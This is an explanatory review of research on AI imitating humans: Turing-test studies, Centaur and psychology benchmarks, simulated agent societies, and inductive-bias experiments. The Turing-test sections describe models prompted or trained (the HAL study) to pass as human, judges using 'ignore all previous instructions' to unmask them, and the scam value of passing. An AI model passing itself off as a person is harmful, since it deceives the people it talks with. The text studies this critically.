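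Both models did much worse without the persona prompt. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. A newer model, GPT-5.2, seems able to do both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic.

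In May 2026, 36 people played against GPT-5.2 in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would beat chance, because Finnish is scarce in training data and people speak it quite differently from how they write it. Instead, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The sample is small, and judges with a true accuracy of 60% would do this badly or worse about one time in five. The model also had an advantage because its instructions included the length of the human's answer.

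### What judges look for

In the games that Jones and Bergen ran, judges made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, emotions or experiences in 50%. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the chess and arithmetic questions Turing imagined. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style or the flow of the conversation. Some took ELIZA for a person because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

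Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. A partner who didn't know something that any AI should know was usually human.

The Finnish judges were especially poor at using style. On 23 occasions they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right twice and wrong 15 times. In earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to another community, language had been the most reliable clue. The Finnish judges could presumably recognize colloquial Finnish, but they misjudged whether a machine could write it. As people learn what machines can do, an unchanged model may stop passing.

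### Captions, colours and eye movements

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI systems on six tasks, only one of which was conversation. The project, from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard Medical School, collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems. Three tasks were mainly about language: captioning a picture, giving the first word that a cue brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three were about vision: naming a picture's main colour, listing three things in it, and looking around it, with the path of eye movements counted as the answer.

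Judges then saw one answer at a time, without questioning anyone, and said whether it came from a person or a machine. The laboratory ran 72,191 of these tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Each task's score was the average of the share of human answers that judges called human and the share of machine answers that they called machine. Perfect judges would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. For captions, human judges recognised 67% of the human answers and 46% of the machine ones, a score of about 0.57. Human judges scored between 0.53 and 0.58 on all six tasks.

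The low score for eye movements is probably due more to poor judging than to good imitation. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, judges were right only 50% of the time, so they evidently had little idea what human eye movements look like.

Simple AI judges did much better than people. A standard statistical classifier trained on labelled captions recognised 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones without seeing the pictures. Similar classifiers easily beat people at judging lists of objects and eye movements, though people were better at judging colours. Some of the classifiers' advantage came from training. When the caption classifier had only 40 labelled examples, as many as the human judges received in a separate experiment, people did better. Classifiers were also slightly worse than people at judging conversations when they hadn't been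 trained on the AI system involved.

Skill at imitation was little related to ordinary performance. The laboratory checked this for captions, where standard scores measure how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. The evidence is weaker outside captioning, and in the object task the best imitator also had outstanding accuracy.

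Machines can also detect differences that people missed in live conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party games. The human judges had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89%. Persona prompts cut Opus's accuracy from 96% to 59% and people's from 69% to 40%. They hardly affected GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording. But GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model. Opus identified ELIZA every time.

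The best AI judges are newer than the models they judged and may have seen those models' writing in training, so they might do worse against current models. AI judges can also do worse than people when the dialogues are spoken. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people were right 73% of the time and nine AI judges averaged 45%.

### Training a model to seem human

If judges go by casual style and brevity, developers can train a model to supply them. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, turned the same 557 pairs of transcripts into a training signal in four steps:

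1. GPT-5 read each pair, guessed which partner was human and gave its reasons, 2,735 in all.
2. The researchers grouped similar reasons and had a language model condense them into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."
3. GPT-5 rated each partner from 1 to 5 on every statement.
4. A logistic regression found the weights that best separated people from machines. The researchers kept the 16 statements with the largest weights, positive or negative, which classified 77% of the partners correctly.

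The human-likeness score is w₁A₁ + … + w₁₆A₁₆ − 2.66, where Aᵢ is the rating on statement i and wᵢ is its weight. A score of zero means a 50% chance of being human. Brief, casual replies have the largest weight, 1.37, so one more point on that statement multiplies the odds of being human by e^1.37, or about four. Small typos have a weight of 0.71. Natural, idiomatic phrasing has a weight of −0.73 and playful humour −0.31, although both were originally considered signs of a human. The weights reflect differences between the particular people and chatbots studied, and some of those chatbots had instructions to use slang.

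Hasan and colleagues tried the score on practice conversations between doctors and cancer patients, in which human actors or an older AI model played the patients. In a random pair of one human and one AI conversation, the human one scored higher about 91% of the time. Yet the average human conversation scored −1.66, which the formula converts to a 16% chance of being human. The score could still rank conversations in the new setting, but its cut-off no longer worked.

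The researchers had AI models generate seven dialogues for each of 1,800 invented patients and kept 7,175 pairs in which one dialogue scored clearly higher. They then trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring dialogue, and the models' scores rose. To see whether people noticed, they asked 69 participants to play a doctor and compare two chatbot patients at a time. A trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B won 62% of the available points, against 54% for the untrained version and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. The trained model seemed more human than the other chatbots, but no real person played the patient, so the comparisons don't show whether anyone would mistake it for a person.

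Training on the score also changes what it means. In the original transcripts, typos were evidence of a human because people make them when they type quickly and most chatbots don't. A model trained on the score makes typos because training rewarded them, so its typos no longer tell us much about whether it resembles people in other ways. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to become less useful once they become targets.

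The formula also doesn't penalise overdoing a trait. The highest possible score goes to a partner who is as terse, misspelt and impatient as the scale allows, and who never jokes or asks a follow-up question. The trained Qwen model didn't go that far, but its ratings varied less than before on several traits, including brevity. Hasan and colleagues could see this because they can inspect each trait in their score separately. A fresh set of human judges is a better check than the score, though not a fully independent one, because many participants said they had judged by brevity or casual language, which the training had rewarded.

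### Longer games and better judges

According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Turing never specified how long the game should last, but every implementation has limited it. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 15-minute games instead of five-minute ones. Online workers picked GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games and Llama in 56%, so both passed again. In the five-minute games, online workers had picked Llama 65% of the time. The drop could be chance, but we would expect a drop if more time helps judges.

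Extra time helps only if judges use it well. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge asked only around five questions. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern when AI models judge each other. When Google's Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude detected the imitation 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. Ministral, a weaker judge, almost never detected Gemini, regardless of the number of turns.

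Judges who can ask their own questions may do far better than those who only read. Kreiman's laboratory also ran a live version, in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 and identified them correctly every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed that it was an AI by refusing a question or saying so directly. Judges made some mistakes with a Llama model whose safeguards were disabled, but they improved as the conversation went on. Among the conversations that judges only read, those about technology were easier to classify (0.60) than those about music (0.53).

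Expertise may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The laboratory recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the machine answers than other people did, but no more of the human answers. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much judges said they knew about language models. Self-reported knowledge is different, however, from the skill of specialists who know a model's weaknesses and have practised finding them.

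Critics can fairly argue that a long adversarial test by experts would be much more demanding than the usual five minutes with a lay judge. In small talk, a model only needs to sound plausible for a few messages. Over several hours, an expert could check whether its life story stays consistent, teach it something new and return to it later, or keep testing one weakness. A single reliable giveaway would be enough to identify the model. Jones and Bergen themselves propose games of an hour or more, expert judges, payment for correct verdicts and practice with feedback.

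Passing the existing tests shows that a language model, with suitable instructions, can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat without most people noticing. That ability is already useful to a scammer. A pass doesn't show that the model would go undetected under skilled questioning, or that its behaviour matches people's in ways that judges don't think to check.

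## Do language models respond like people in psychology experiments?

Psychologists have designed thousands of tasks to show how people choose, learn and remember. Some reveal habits that a judge in a Turing test wouldn't think to check. Many experiments leave a full record of what each participant saw and did, so researchers can give a language model the record up to a given choice and see how well the model predicts that choice.

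### How an experiment becomes a score

Researchers first have to turn the experiment into text. In one transcript that Binz and colleagues reproduce, the instructions tell the participant to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't. Each word then appears with the key the participant pressed. This person correctly rejected "bunkpunk" and "westscheme" and accepted "bloodshed", but also rejected "seaplane", which is a real word. A human-like model should assign some probability to that mistake.

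Before each of a person's responses, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) for that response is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what the person did. The NLL is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Researchers average the NLL over all responses, and a lower average means the model predicted them better.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and picks the left one 80% of the time, in no particular order. Three models could predict these choices as follows.

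| Model's probability for "left" | NLL when the person goes left | NLL when the person goes right | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The second and third models both favour "left", so both are 80% accurate. But the third has a worse NLL than a coin flip because it gives very little probability to a choice the person makes a fifth of the time. Unlike accuracy, NLL rewards a model for matching how often people make each choice.

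The best possible score in this example is 0.50, not zero, because the person's choices are partly random. In a real experiment nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers compare models with one another or with guessing.

### Centaur

In 2025, a group led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, published Centaur in the journal *Nature*. They made Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a dataset called Psych-101. It contains transcripts from 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The experiments cover subjects such as risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI That Thinks Like Us*.

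The group tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data and compared it with cognitive models, which are small sets of equations that psychologists write for particular tasks. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, a result that even the critical commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts. Centaur also outperformed the original Llama.

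The New York Times (2025) described several tests of Centaur on new tasks. In one experiment from Centaur's training data, participants had steered a spaceship in search of treasure. When the researchers replaced the spaceship with a flying carpet, people kept their old strategy, and so did Centaur. This was a fairly easy test because only the story changed. Centaur also answered logic questions, a type of task not included in its training, and tended to get the same ones right and wrong as people did. In a third test, people had watched two opponents play games similar to rock-paper-scissors. They learned to predict the moves of human players but struggled to predict moves generated by an equation, and so did Centaur.

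The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to one participant and test it on other choices by the same person. Here, both Centaur and the cognitive models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, but Centaur could pick up each person's habits from the earlier part of the transcript. Some of its lead may therefore come from adapting to individuals, which the cognitive models could have done better under the usual procedure.

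### Predicting a choice and producing a session

Helmholtz Munich describes Centaur as something like a virtual laboratory. To serve as one, it has to simulate participants. This is harder than predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones, because a simulation has to build on the model's own previous choices.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reversal-learning task. A player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. For the first 50 trials, machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20% of the time. The odds then swap without warning. People and animals usually change machines several trials later.

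A model could simply predict, with a fixed probability, that the player will repeat their last choice. If the player does so 90% of the time, the model can set that probability to 0.9. Its average NLL is then −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would get by guessing. When the player moves to machine 2 after the swap, the model is wrong once. After that, the player's last choice in the transcript is machine 2, so the model predicts machine 2.

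When the same model plays on its own, it does no better than chance. It starts with a random machine, stays with it for ten trials on average, and then switches regardless of what it has won. Over many runs, it picks machine 1 half the time both before and after the swap. It predicted well only because the transcript it was given at each step contained the earlier choices of someone who was learning.

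Namazova and colleagues then tested Centaur on this task with data generated by an equation instead of by people. In the equation, each machine's estimated value starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards the result of each play (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). A win raises the estimate to 0.75, and a loss after that lowers it to 0.375. The larger the gap between the two estimates, the more often the simulated player picks the machine with the higher estimate. With a gap of 0.5, it does so about 78% of the time.

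Centaur predicted this player's choices better than Llama did. But when the two models played for themselves, Llama's adaptation to the swap was closer to the simulated player's. In some runs, Centaur stayed with machine 1 to the end, and in others it split its choices about evenly. The result shows that Centaur often fails to adapt, but because the comparison data were artificial, it doesn't show exactly how far Centaur is from people.

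The other two tasks did use human data. In the horizon task, the experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the participant then has either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur had been trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised equation, although this part of the test used data from only six people. When Centaur played on its own, it did not explore more with six choices than with one, which is the difference the task was designed to reveal.

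The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without notice. Centaur kept using old rules and failed to stick to current ones much more often than people did. Its predictions were also worse than those of the specialised model.

According to the New York Times, Centaur's developers had reported that it played the spaceship game by itself and found the same search strategies as human volunteers. So Centaur can simulate people on some tasks but not others, and researchers can't tell which from its NLL. Researchers who want artificial participants need to compare whole simulated sessions with human ones.

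### What the predictions depend on

Another criticism is that Centaur may not be using the instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and changed the transcripts in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the list of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the list of choices remained.

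Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or alternate. They expected a model that understood the instructions to fall to about chance without them. That standard is too strict, because the remaining text still showed what the person chose and won, and a human reader could have worked out much of the task from it. Even the model that just predicts a repeat of the last choice needs only a list of choices. The participants in the transcripts had plainly not obeyed the order to answer J, so a good predictor of their choices should ignore it too.

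Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it uses some of what Liu and Ding removed. But their results show that it can beat cognitive models without the instructions the participants were given, so beating them is poor evidence of understanding. Centaur's developers do not seem to have answered this point in public. Live Science asked them about a critical study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* and had received no reply by publication.

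It is also unclear how much training on human choices improved Centaur's fit to human behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gave five other language models a description of one task, in which a first choice affects which options come next. Some fitted 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur. But the study estimated their probabilities by asking each question 150 times with randomness set to zero. At that setting, a model mostly repeats its most likely answer, so the counts are poor estimates of the probabilities needed to calculate NLL.

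### Prediction and explanation

Many cognitive scientists object that Centaur would not explain the mind even if its predictions were perfect. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to rule out some behaviour. Any serious theory of memory, for example, rules out people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if its training data contained it, so Orr, Cranford and colleagues call it a model of behaviour without cognition.

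Binz largely agreed, telling the New York Times that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. If a theory has an NLL of 0.60 on some task and Centaur has 0.45, the choices must contain regularities that the theory misses, because Centaur could not have predicted pure randomness either. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers used this idea to improve an interpretable model of one task repeatedly, until it predicted almost as well as Centaur.

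Critics also dispute how general Centaur is. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) argues that it performs one task, not 160, because in every experiment it reads the start of a story about a participant and continues it. Centaur indeed never takes part in the experiments, but whether it performs only one task depends on how we define a task. Orr and colleagues define a task partly by the procedure an agent uses, then describe Centaur's procedure so broadly that it is the same in every experiment. We would need evidence beyond its behaviour to know whether the network does different things internally when it reads about memory and when it reads about gambling.

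*Not Even Wrong* also makes the more practical complaint that people and Centaur took different tests. The original experiments often used pictures and strict timing, while Centaur reads a written description of them. Nobody has given the written versions to people to see whether they would respond the same way.

This may matter most for tasks that depend on speed or memory. Helmholtz Munich says that Centaur predicts reaction times "with surprising precision". But the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Bowers and his colleagues found its reaction times and short-term memory very different from people's. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can predict typical reaction times from familiar experiments and still behave strangely when the conditions change. *Centaur: A model without a theory* faults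 the developers for not running such severe tests, and reports "wildly implausible behaviour" in response to simple manipulations or absurd instructions.

### What post-training does

Most researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people use ordinary post-trained chatbots rather than Centaur. To measure how post-training affects models' behavioural similarity to people, Binz and colleagues released a larger dataset, Psych-201, in May 2026. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Compared with Psych-101, it includes more studies of children and of people in different countries.

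Researchers compared base models from three families (Qwen, Llama and the fully open Olmo) with post-trained versions of the same models. The base model predicted people's behavior better in almost every pair. The average gap, measured by Cohen's d, was 0.07 for models trained to handle images, 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason.

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so these effects are very small. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen score from a reasoning model would be worse than one from its base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if post-training made no difference.

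That convention may understate the effect, however, because some human responses are much harder to predict than others. This variation increases the standard deviation and so shrinks d, even if post-training makes every prediction a little worse. For example, if the standard deviation were 0.7 (an invented figure), a d of 0.14 would mean an NLL about 0.1 higher. If the base model gave a person's choice a probability of 60%, the post-trained model would give it about 54%. This loss would be too small to notice in a single answer but clear over thousands.

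The gap also seems to be growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so the growing gap doesn't mean that newer chatbots predict people less well than older ones. Binz and colleagues report this trend only for Qwen, and they did not test the leading closed models.

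Post-training may make models too sure of themselves, like the 99% model in the table above. That would explain at most part of the result, because post-trained models were also less accurate, and overconfidence alone would not lower accuracy.

The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in language experiments because they are models of human language, and in reasoning experiments because human writing contains our shortcuts and biases. They suggest that training for correct answers then removes some of those biases. This explanation fits the pattern, though the study didn't test it directly. The gap may be larger in everyday use than the study measured, because the main comparison left out the special formatting that chatbots normally receive, and adding it made the instruction-tuned models' predictions worse.

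Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. On Psych-201 experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's answers better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. But Centaur was trained to give the answers people gave, not to be useful. No one has yet shown that a model can be a good assistant and still match people as well as its base model does.

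### Telling the model whom to imitate

Researchers often try to make a chatbot more human-like by giving it a persona, such as a 35-year-old woman from Spain. Psych-201 can be used to check whether this helps predict real individuals, since it includes many participants' age, gender, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire scores. Binz and colleagues wrote these details as an interview and put it before the transcript.

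It made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 (slightly better). The result was the same in developmental studies alone, where age is known to affect how people behave.

One possible reason is that the transcript already reveals a lot about the participant. When a model has a record of someone's 50 risky bets, adding that the person is 19 does little to improve its predictions. Personas might help more at the start of a session, or when the aim is to reproduce the spread of answers in a population. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, which shows that personas can change how a model comes across, but not that they help it predict what a particular person will choose.

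### Societies of simulated people

Some researchers let many language models interact, hoping to study how groups cooperate or form conventions. This is a demanding generative test because each simulated person responds to the others, so small errors can build up. Bin Tareaf (2026) had 12 open models play five kinds of game with well-known human results, and used equivalence tests to decide whether the models' behaviour matched those results (*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*).

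In the public goods game, each of four players receives 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Each player then gets 0.4 points for every point in the pool, so a contributed point returns 1.6 points to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. People typically give about half of their points in the first round and around 15% by the tenth.

Eight of the 11 models with enough data came within ten percentage points of people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, three gave the same and only one gave less. A simple rule that bases each player's contribution on what others gave matched people much better, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%.

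Bin Tareaf found that the option to punish other players, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other, no model's cooperation rate fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. Simply listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

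Larger models were not consistently more human-like. In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and gets a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. As Qwen3 models grew from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the distance between their spread of requests and people's fell steadily from 0.64 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the public goods game, the largest Qwen3 model also ended fairly near the human figure but started far too low, and the larger of two Qwen2.5 models ended further from people than the smaller one. All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the leading models might behave differently.

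Even a match with people can mislead, because the model may be repeating a famous result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down offers below about a third of the points. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer gave the second player 40 points, making it sensible to refuse anything lower. Qwen3-32B refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37. It seems to have applied the usual human threshold, which was too low under the new rules. Only one model, which had reasoning training, set the correct threshold, but it was no closer than the others to human levels of cooperation.

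Gao, Lee and colleagues had given a similar warning in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Bin Tareaf cites their work as evidence that models fail to reproduce the distribution of human answers, and that the ways they fail are unpredictable. If so, a model's success in one experiment gives little assurance that it will succeed in the next, and researchers still need human data from the setting they want to simulate.

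## Do machines generalise from experience as people do?

A model that imitates people in one setting may fail to do so in another, because no set of past examples settles what to do in a new case. Suppose a learner sees three red circles, each labelled "dax", and three blue squares, each labelled "wug". All six examples fit both the rule "daxes are red" and the rule "daxes are round". The examples therefore don't settle whether a red square is a dax or a wug.

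A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules. The bias can come from the learner's design, its training or what it already knows. An English speaker, for instance, has learned thousands of names for objects, and most of those names group objects by shape.

As with easy subtraction problems, accuracy on ordinary items can't reveal such a bias, because the shape rule and the colour rule give the same answers for new red circles and blue squares. The rules always disagree on red squares and blue circles, but those items have no correct answer, so we have to ask people how they would label them. If 90% call the red square a wug, a machine that follows shape agrees with most people, while one that follows colour agrees with only 10%.

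Ilievski and colleagues, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, distinguish three meanings of "generalisation": the process of getting from examples to something general, the rule or concept that results, and its application to new cases. When a learner says "wug", we see only the application. We have to infer the rule, and we know even less about how the learner arrived at it.

### Shape and texture

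The best-known test of this kind uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used an algorithm to give a photograph of a cat the skin of an elephant while keeping the cat's outline. They showed the result to ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost no probability for any kind of cat.

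Researchers usually summarise such answers as a shape bias. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) calculates it by dividing the number of answers that name the shape by the number that name either the shape or the texture. If a network names the shape in 20 pictures out of 100, the texture in 60 and something else in the other 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. The last 20 pictures don't count, so two systems with the same shape bias can differ a lot in how often they recognise either the shape or the texture.

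People in the original study had a shape bias of about 96%, while ResNet-50's was about 22%. But when Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its shape bias rose to about 81%. Much of the network's bias towards texture evidently came from its training pictures rather than its design.

The gap has narrowed a great deal since then. Vision transformers rely less on texture than the older convolutional networks. In 2023, Google researchers reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and another group that included Geirhos reported 99% for Imagen, an image generator they had adapted as a classifier. People score slightly below 99%, so a higher shape bias is not always more human-like. For chatbots that accept pictures, shape bias also depends on the wording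 of the question. In a 2024 study by Gavrikov and colleagues, it ranged from 49% to 72% across different prompts.

Critics doubt that the conflict images fairly test shape against texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) observes that the images seem to contain much more texture than shape, since the elephant skin often fills the background as well as the cat. When the researchers made the background white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture grew. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline, and notes that people answered by choosing from a set of icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

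Most of these objections also apply to the people, who saw the same overloaded pictures and still relied on shape. The objections do more to weaken the claim that networks ignore shape than the claim that networks and people differed. The icons are a more serious problem, because only the people used them.

Studies of children's shape bias use a different procedure. An experimenter names an unfamiliar object, then shows the child two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and asks which has the same name. When *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination* tested networks with similar pictures and a similar procedure, they preferred shape too, trained networks more than untrained ones. So even for the networks of that time, it was too simple to say that networks use texture and people use shape.

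### Learning a category from a few pictures

The conflict images show which cue a trained network relies on, but not how a learner's guesses change from one example to the next. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tracked those changes in people in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. In their first task, 91 participants delivered gifts to two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. In each of 120 trials, participants saw a new photograph, chose a dinosaur and found out whether they were right. The dinosaurs' tastes depended on a single property of the pictured thing (how metallic, food-related or animal-related it was), which participants had to discover.

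In the second task, 82 people each made 60 choices between two photographs. After each choice, they saw the rewards for both photographs. The rewards depended on the same properties. No photograph appeared twice, so remembering old answers didn't help. People did better than chance at both tasks and improved as they went on.

Demircan and colleagues recorded the internal response of each of 86 networks to each photograph, as a long list of numbers. The networks did not play the games themselves. Instead, for each network, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to the responses and outcomes from the trials so far and used it to predict the next outcome. They then tested how well these predictions accounted for the participant's choices. Their score was McFadden's R², which is 1 minus the model's NLL divided by the NLL of random guessing. If guessing has an average NLL of 0.69 and a model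 has 0.50, the score is 1 − 0.50/0.69, or about 0.28.

The step-by-step learning was therefore the researchers' own linear method, which was the same for every network in a task. The networks differed in how they represented the pictures, so the results show which representations make human-like learning possible, but not that any network learns new categories as people do.

All but one of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than chance. The best were versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions. In the dinosaur task, 16 networks, 14 of them CLIP models, predicted people's choices better than the properties that determined the correct answers. This is possible because people make mistakes that those properties can't predict, and CLIP sometimes made the same ones.

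Several properties of the networks went along with a better fit to people:

| Property of the network | Correlation with fit to people's choices |
|---|---|
| Responses similar to the features that defined the tasks | 0.67 |
| More images in training | 0.52 |
| More parameters | 0.48 |
| Greater separation between kinds of object | 0.29 |
| More dimensions needed to describe its responses | −0.32 |

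These correlations don't establish causes, because CLIP models also tend to be large and to have been trained on the most pictures, from 400 million to two billion. Demircan and colleagues therefore compared networks that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures. Networks that learned to match pictures with captions still predicted people better than SimCLR networks, which learn only to recognise altered copies of the same picture, and networks that learned both tasks did best.

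The same comparison undermined part of the table. The SimCLR networks separated objects more clearly, needed fewer dimensions and resembled the task's features more closely, yet they predicted people less well. So captions don't help simply by strengthening these three properties. They may just contain information that the pictures don't.

Networks that researchers had adjusted to resemble people in other ways, such as in which pictures they treat as similar, didn't consistently predict people's learning better, and one of the three adjustment methods made the predictions worse. Networks that relied more on the same parts of a picture as people do also tended to predict people's learning less well (a correlation of −0.48).

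### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to study abstract rules with less help from the lifetime of associations that photographs carry. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler version with 480 test grids built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) recounts that people initially scored 91% on it and GPT-4 scored 25%.

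That difference in accuracy has disappeared for the best models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares three models from 2025 with the people in the original ConceptARC study, looking at the rules they stated as well as their answer grids. The human score here is 73%, not 91%, because it counts only first attempts.

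In one puzzle, several objects are stacked above one another, and the rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. A human participant wrote essentially that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers were only there to give the grid to a language model as text, and had no meaning in the puzzle. Both rules fitted every example, but they gave different answers on the new grid, and Gemini's was wrong.

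In another puzzle, the intended rule was to report the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent colours, putting their numbers in order and taking the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule also fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. Claude and the participant would get the same score on a test of accuracy alone.

The researchers classified each rule as the intended one, another that fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit them. The last column below shows how many correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one. The models' figures are for medium reasoning effort with access to programming tools.

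| | Correct, puzzle as numbers | Correct, puzzle as picture | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% |

People's rules also more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. The rule someone writes down may not be the one they used, but in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid followed from its stated rule.

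The human figure of 7% is uncertain because about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, level with o3. That is an extreme assumption, but the true gap could be much smaller than the table shows.

The last column also compares models that read numbers with people who saw pictures. People solving the puzzles from rows of digits might well start sorting the digits too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are challenging the inference from high scores to human-like reasoning. That reply is fair for that inference, but we would need people to solve the numeric version to find out whether models have a different inductive bias from people or were just given the puzzle in a different form.

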